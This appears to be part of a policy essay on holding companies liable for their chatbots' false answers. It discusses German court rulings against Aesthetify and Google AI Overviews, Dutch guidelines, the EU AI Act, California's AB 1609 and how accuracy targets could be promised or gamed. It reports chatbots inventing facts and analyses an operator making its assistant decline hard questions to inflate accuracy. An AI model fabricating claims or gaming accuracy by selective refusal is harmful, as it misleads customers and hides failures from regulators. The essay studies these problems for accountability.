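One case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. On 3 April 2025, a visitor to its website asked the chatbot whether its directors, two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither man had completed any specialist training. In reply to two more questions, it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

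A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once and admitted the error, but refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the chatbot repeated it. The association sued. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to pay €260 for the warning letter and to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach.

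Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. It also said another firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's texts, which contained no false statements about the directors' qualifications. The court replied that the company decided how the chatbot communicated with customers. As proof, it noted that after the complaint Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist.

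That filter can also block true answers, a problem the court did not need to consider. Aesthetify's website had advertised that some of its current or former doctors did hold specialist titles, and the filter could suppress a correct answer about one of them. A legal order against false statements can therefore produce needless refusals.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the German ruling with the Canadian one and describes early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The German ruling is not final. CMS's *Germany* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

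The other ruling concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". The summary began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to companies that trick people into subscriptions. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026).

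Because search engines display other people's pages, German courts have long held that they normally have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains why the court refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews. The summary used its own words and structure to connect the publishers to dubious companies, and none of the linked pages supported that connection. The publishers therefore couldn't sue the people who wrote those pages, so nobody would be responsible if Google wasn't.

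The court also rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. It reasoned that the summary made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to verify its summaries.

The court's most relevant finding for measurement is that Google could compare an AI Overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. This comparison is a groundedness check. The court left open whether Google must check before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained on 2 February and a similar text still appeared eight days later. The judgment therefore doesn't establish a general duty to monitor every answer.

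The ruling is also provisional, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) nevertheless concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says." The trend towards liability is fairly clear, since Vetrugno also cites a Hamburg court that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. But a higher court could still reverse either of the May rulings, and claimants don't always win. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary was not false. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court refused a perfume company an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation scents, though that dispute concerned trade marks and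 unfair competition.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end a US defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. The decision does not settle whether Google is liable.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators among those making businesses pay for invented answers. An operator's insurance may not cover these losses. A July headline in Claims Journal reads "Interest in AI Exclusions Growing With Omnipresent Risk". An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from a policy, so the shop should find out whether its existing liability insurance has one for AI.

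An insurer willing to cover wrong answers could pay individual claims or pay whenever accuracy falls below an agreed level. Individual claims are easier to handle because a settlement or judgment determines the amount of the loss. Cover for a fall in accuracy would depend on the same uncertain estimates from samples as a vendor's guarantee.

Liability can also allow less failure than an internal target. The shop's error budget permits 400 bad answers in four weeks, while the Hamm order prohibits any culpable repetition of the three false claims. Since a fine requires fault, a record of careful testing might help a company whose service repeated a claim once, but the company would have to persuade a court that it was not at fault.

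### What regulators ask for

In October 2025, the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, and data protection authority, AP, called on organisations to make sure that chatbots don't give "incorrect, evasive or misleading information" (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025)). In spring 2026, ACM (2026) invited comments on several subjects, including correct and reliable answers. It planned to publish draft guidelines in the summer, but the draft appeared on 30 November.

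The two authorities find that chatbots are often not good enough. According to Nieuws.nl, they describe people who get wrong information, get stuck in an endless series of questions or cannot reach an employee, and chatbots that process personal data unnecessarily. The draft has five principles: tell people they are talking to a chatbot, make it accessible to everyone, give correct information, provide effective contact with staff when necessary, and monitor the risks.

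Welingelichte Kringen reports that in research on the chatbots of Dutch municipalities, only one answer in ten was correct. The article doesn't describe the questions or the grading, and both can greatly affect the result. For example, one grader might pass a chatbot that sends a resident to the right web page without answering the question, while another might fail it. The figure is therefore a reason to test municipal chatbots properly, but not a reliable estimate of how often they are wrong.

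Neither news report mentions a numerical target for correct answers. The draft is not binding, and organisations can comment until 11 January 2027, but it is based on rules that already bind companies. For example, a company that sells online must give customers a phone number and an email address before they sign a contract.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* sets out the duty, and NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven* reported its start. An assistant that introduces itself as an AI can meet this duty even if it then gives the wrong returns deadline. The Act's heavier duties, including monitoring a system after its release, apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing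 whether a person is creditworthy. Answering questions about sofas would not normally be high-risk. The Act did not help the Munich publishers either, because the court found that it only allowed them to complain to a supervisory authority.

From 1 January 2027, a California law called AB 1609 will regulate access to staff at companies with revenue above $500 million. They will have 15 minutes to put a customer through to a member of staff or arrange to phone later. PYMNTS reports fines of up to $5,000 per violation. European consumers have no general equivalent. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* describes this as a gap and says a planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, could close it.

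The Californian rule limits a response time, which makes it much easier to verify than a rule about correctness. An inspector can check a log for when the customer asked for a person and when the company connected one or booked the call, without knowing the returns policy or deciding whether an answer was pushy. If 1,000 customers asked for a person in one day and the company kept to the limit for 99% of them, ten would still have waited too long. If each counted as a violation, the fines for that day could reach $50,000.

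Keeping the rule this simple means it covers little. It doesn't help a customer who believes a false answer and never asks for a person. A company could also meet the limit with staff who know no more than the chatbot. Somebody also has to decide when the 15 minutes begin, because they may never start if the assistant fails to recognise "can I talk to someone?" as a request.

Easy verification doesn't guarantee compliance, either. Since May 2022, Dutch companies have had to display a phone number and email address somewhere easy to find, according to Hart van Nederland, but the Consumentenbond says many don't comply.

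### Would a promise help the customer?

The best argument for promising behavioural targets is that customers can't check the AI's answers themselves. They ask about a returns policy, for example, because they don't know it. The Munich court recognised this when it refused to require users to verify what they read.

But a promise is hard to enforce when customers can't tell that an answer is wrong. People notice an outage and can ask for compensation, but a customer who is wrongly told that the returns deadline has passed may never find out. A promise about the average is even weaker. If the shop promises that 99% of its answers will be correct and meets that target, a customer who received one of the wrong answers has no claim under the promise.

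The shop could instead promise to honour whatever its assistant says about prices, deadlines and fees. This requires no sampling or judge, and customers can prove a claim with a screenshot. If the shop stayed within its error budget, the promise would cost at most the £12,000 that the budget already accepts every four weeks, and probably much less, since few customers would claim. The shop would need a cap and an exception for people who coax the assistant into an absurd discount. A health insurer can't rely on such a promise for advice about chest pain, because no later payment can make up for the harm caused by a delayed ambulance.

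Small losses rarely reach a court, because suing costs more than the customer lost. A consumer association had to bring the case about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, and the judgment came 13 months after the false answers. A promise to honour answers would spare the sofa's owner the effort of suing, and regulators can act on errors too small for anyone to sue over. For large losses, opponents may be right that another promise adds nothing, because the courts already make companies pay.

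### Who could keep the promise?

Companies that supply language models can object that the quality of an answer depends on the customer's documents and instructions. The sofa answer supports this objection, because the model repeated information from the shop's own page, and improving the model would not have removed that page.

The objection is much weaker for an operator, which chooses the documents, writes the instructions and decides to put the assistant online. It does not fully excuse suppliers either. The court in Hamm treated it as undisputed that Aesthetify's texts contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications, yet the chatbot made three. A supplier can hardly blame the customer's data when its system invents facts that appear in none of the customer's documents.

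Each party could therefore make a promise about what it controls:

| Party | What it controls | What it could promise |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its updates | Notice before a change, and access to the old version for a stated time |
| Software vendor | The search, the filters and the standard instructions | A minimum score on a fixed test that uses the operator's current documents |
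| Operator | The documents, the remit and the decision to offer the service | To honour statements about prices, deadlines and fees |

The vendor's promise avoids much of the trouble with measuring live accuracy, because both sides can agree on the questions, answers and judge before they sign. But the agreed test is less representative of what real customers will ask. The shop would also have to update the test whenever its policies changed, or the vendor could fail for giving the correct deadline.

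### Comparison and gaming

A law that required every company to reach, say, 95% accuracy would need scores that are comparable across companies, and the scores operators calculate for themselves are not. Changing only the judge used for scoring can move a compliance score by about 0.22, and a shop whose customers mostly ask about opening hours will score higher than one whose customers ask about credit.

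This is a strong objection to comparing operators' own figures, but a regulator could collect its own. Many companies have to give the same answer to certain questions, such as whether a consumer can cancel an online purchase, and a regulator could put the same set of these questions to all of them. It would need about 430 graded answers per company to distinguish 95% accuracy from 90% with the usual margins. Grading the answers of 100 companies at two minutes each would take about 1,430 hours, or some nine months' work for one person. Such a test would not depend on any operator's choice of judge, though it would not cover each company's private rules.

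Gaming is harder to deal with. Suppose the shop publishes a target of 98% and receives 10,000 questions. On 9,000 easy ones, its assistant is right 99% of the time, and on 1,000 hard ones, 80%. It gives 290 bad answers, so its accuracy is 97.1%. The shop then has the assistant decline 800 of the hard questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| Bad answers | 290 | 130 |
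| Accuracy | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Questions declined | 0 | 800 |

The shop now meets its target, but 640 customers who would have received a correct answer get no answer. Whether this is gaming depends on the subject. Losing four correct answers to prevent one bad one isn't worthwhile for questions about fabric, but it might be for questions about medicines. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so anyone who publishes a target should also publish the share of questions declined.

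A company that misses a public target loses customers or pays a fine, so it has a reason to choose a lenient judge, grade easy topics or drop awkward cases from the sample. An internal target can create the same temptation, since a manager's bonus may depend on it, but less is at stake. A regulator can make this kind of manipulation harder by keeping some of its questions secret and replacing them regularly, but it can do little about choices that look like ordinary caution, such as Aesthetify's filter.

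### Publishing methods and incidents

A law could require operators to publish how they measure their service and what has gone wrong, without setting a binding target. Colorado already has something similar for automated decisions with serious consequences. The Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) explains that developers must give documentation to the companies that use their systems, and that those companies must inform people after an adverse decision. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The law covers decisions about people, not the quality of answers, but a documentation duty could work for both.

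The furniture shop's report might read like this:

> In the four weeks to 28 June, our assistant gave 40,000 answers. Staff checked a random sample of 1,400 against our current policies and found 20 wrong. The assistant declined 5% of the questions it should have answered. Until 22 June, it gave some customers an outdated returns deadline. We don't know when this began.

A reader can learn more from this than from "98.6% accurate", including how little the shop knows about the start of the incident. Outsiders can also test the claims. After the British government published an accuracy of 90% for GOV.UK Chat, a tax charity put questions to the service, and the answers suggested that it might be less accurate on tax.

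Disclosure can reward operators who don't check their AI's answers, because they have no incidents to report and look better than careful competitors. The law would therefore have to require a minimum amount of checking, or at least make operators state how many answers they checked. Most customers will never read these reports, so the main readers would be regulators, journalists, insurers and business customers choosing a vendor.

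Companies may also fear that their reports will help people sue them. The Hamm court used Aesthetify's repair as evidence that the company controlled its chatbot, but leaving the false answers online would hardly have helped the company. Legislators could bar the use of incident reports in lawsuits, which would encourage companies to report candidly but deprive claimants of evidence about what the company knew.

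Neither a percentage nor a public report informs the customers who were misled, so a law could require the operator to contact them once it confirms that they received a seriously wrong answer. Compliance is fairly easy to verify, because an inspector can compare the list of affected conversations with the messages sent. The shop could search its logs for the 60-day deadline and write to everyone who received it, perhaps before they tried to return anything. It would have to keep the conversations and know whose they were, so it could not contact a customer who asked about a sofa without giving a name. Under the Dutch draft, chatbots should also ask for no more personal data than they need, which limits how many customers the shop could identify.
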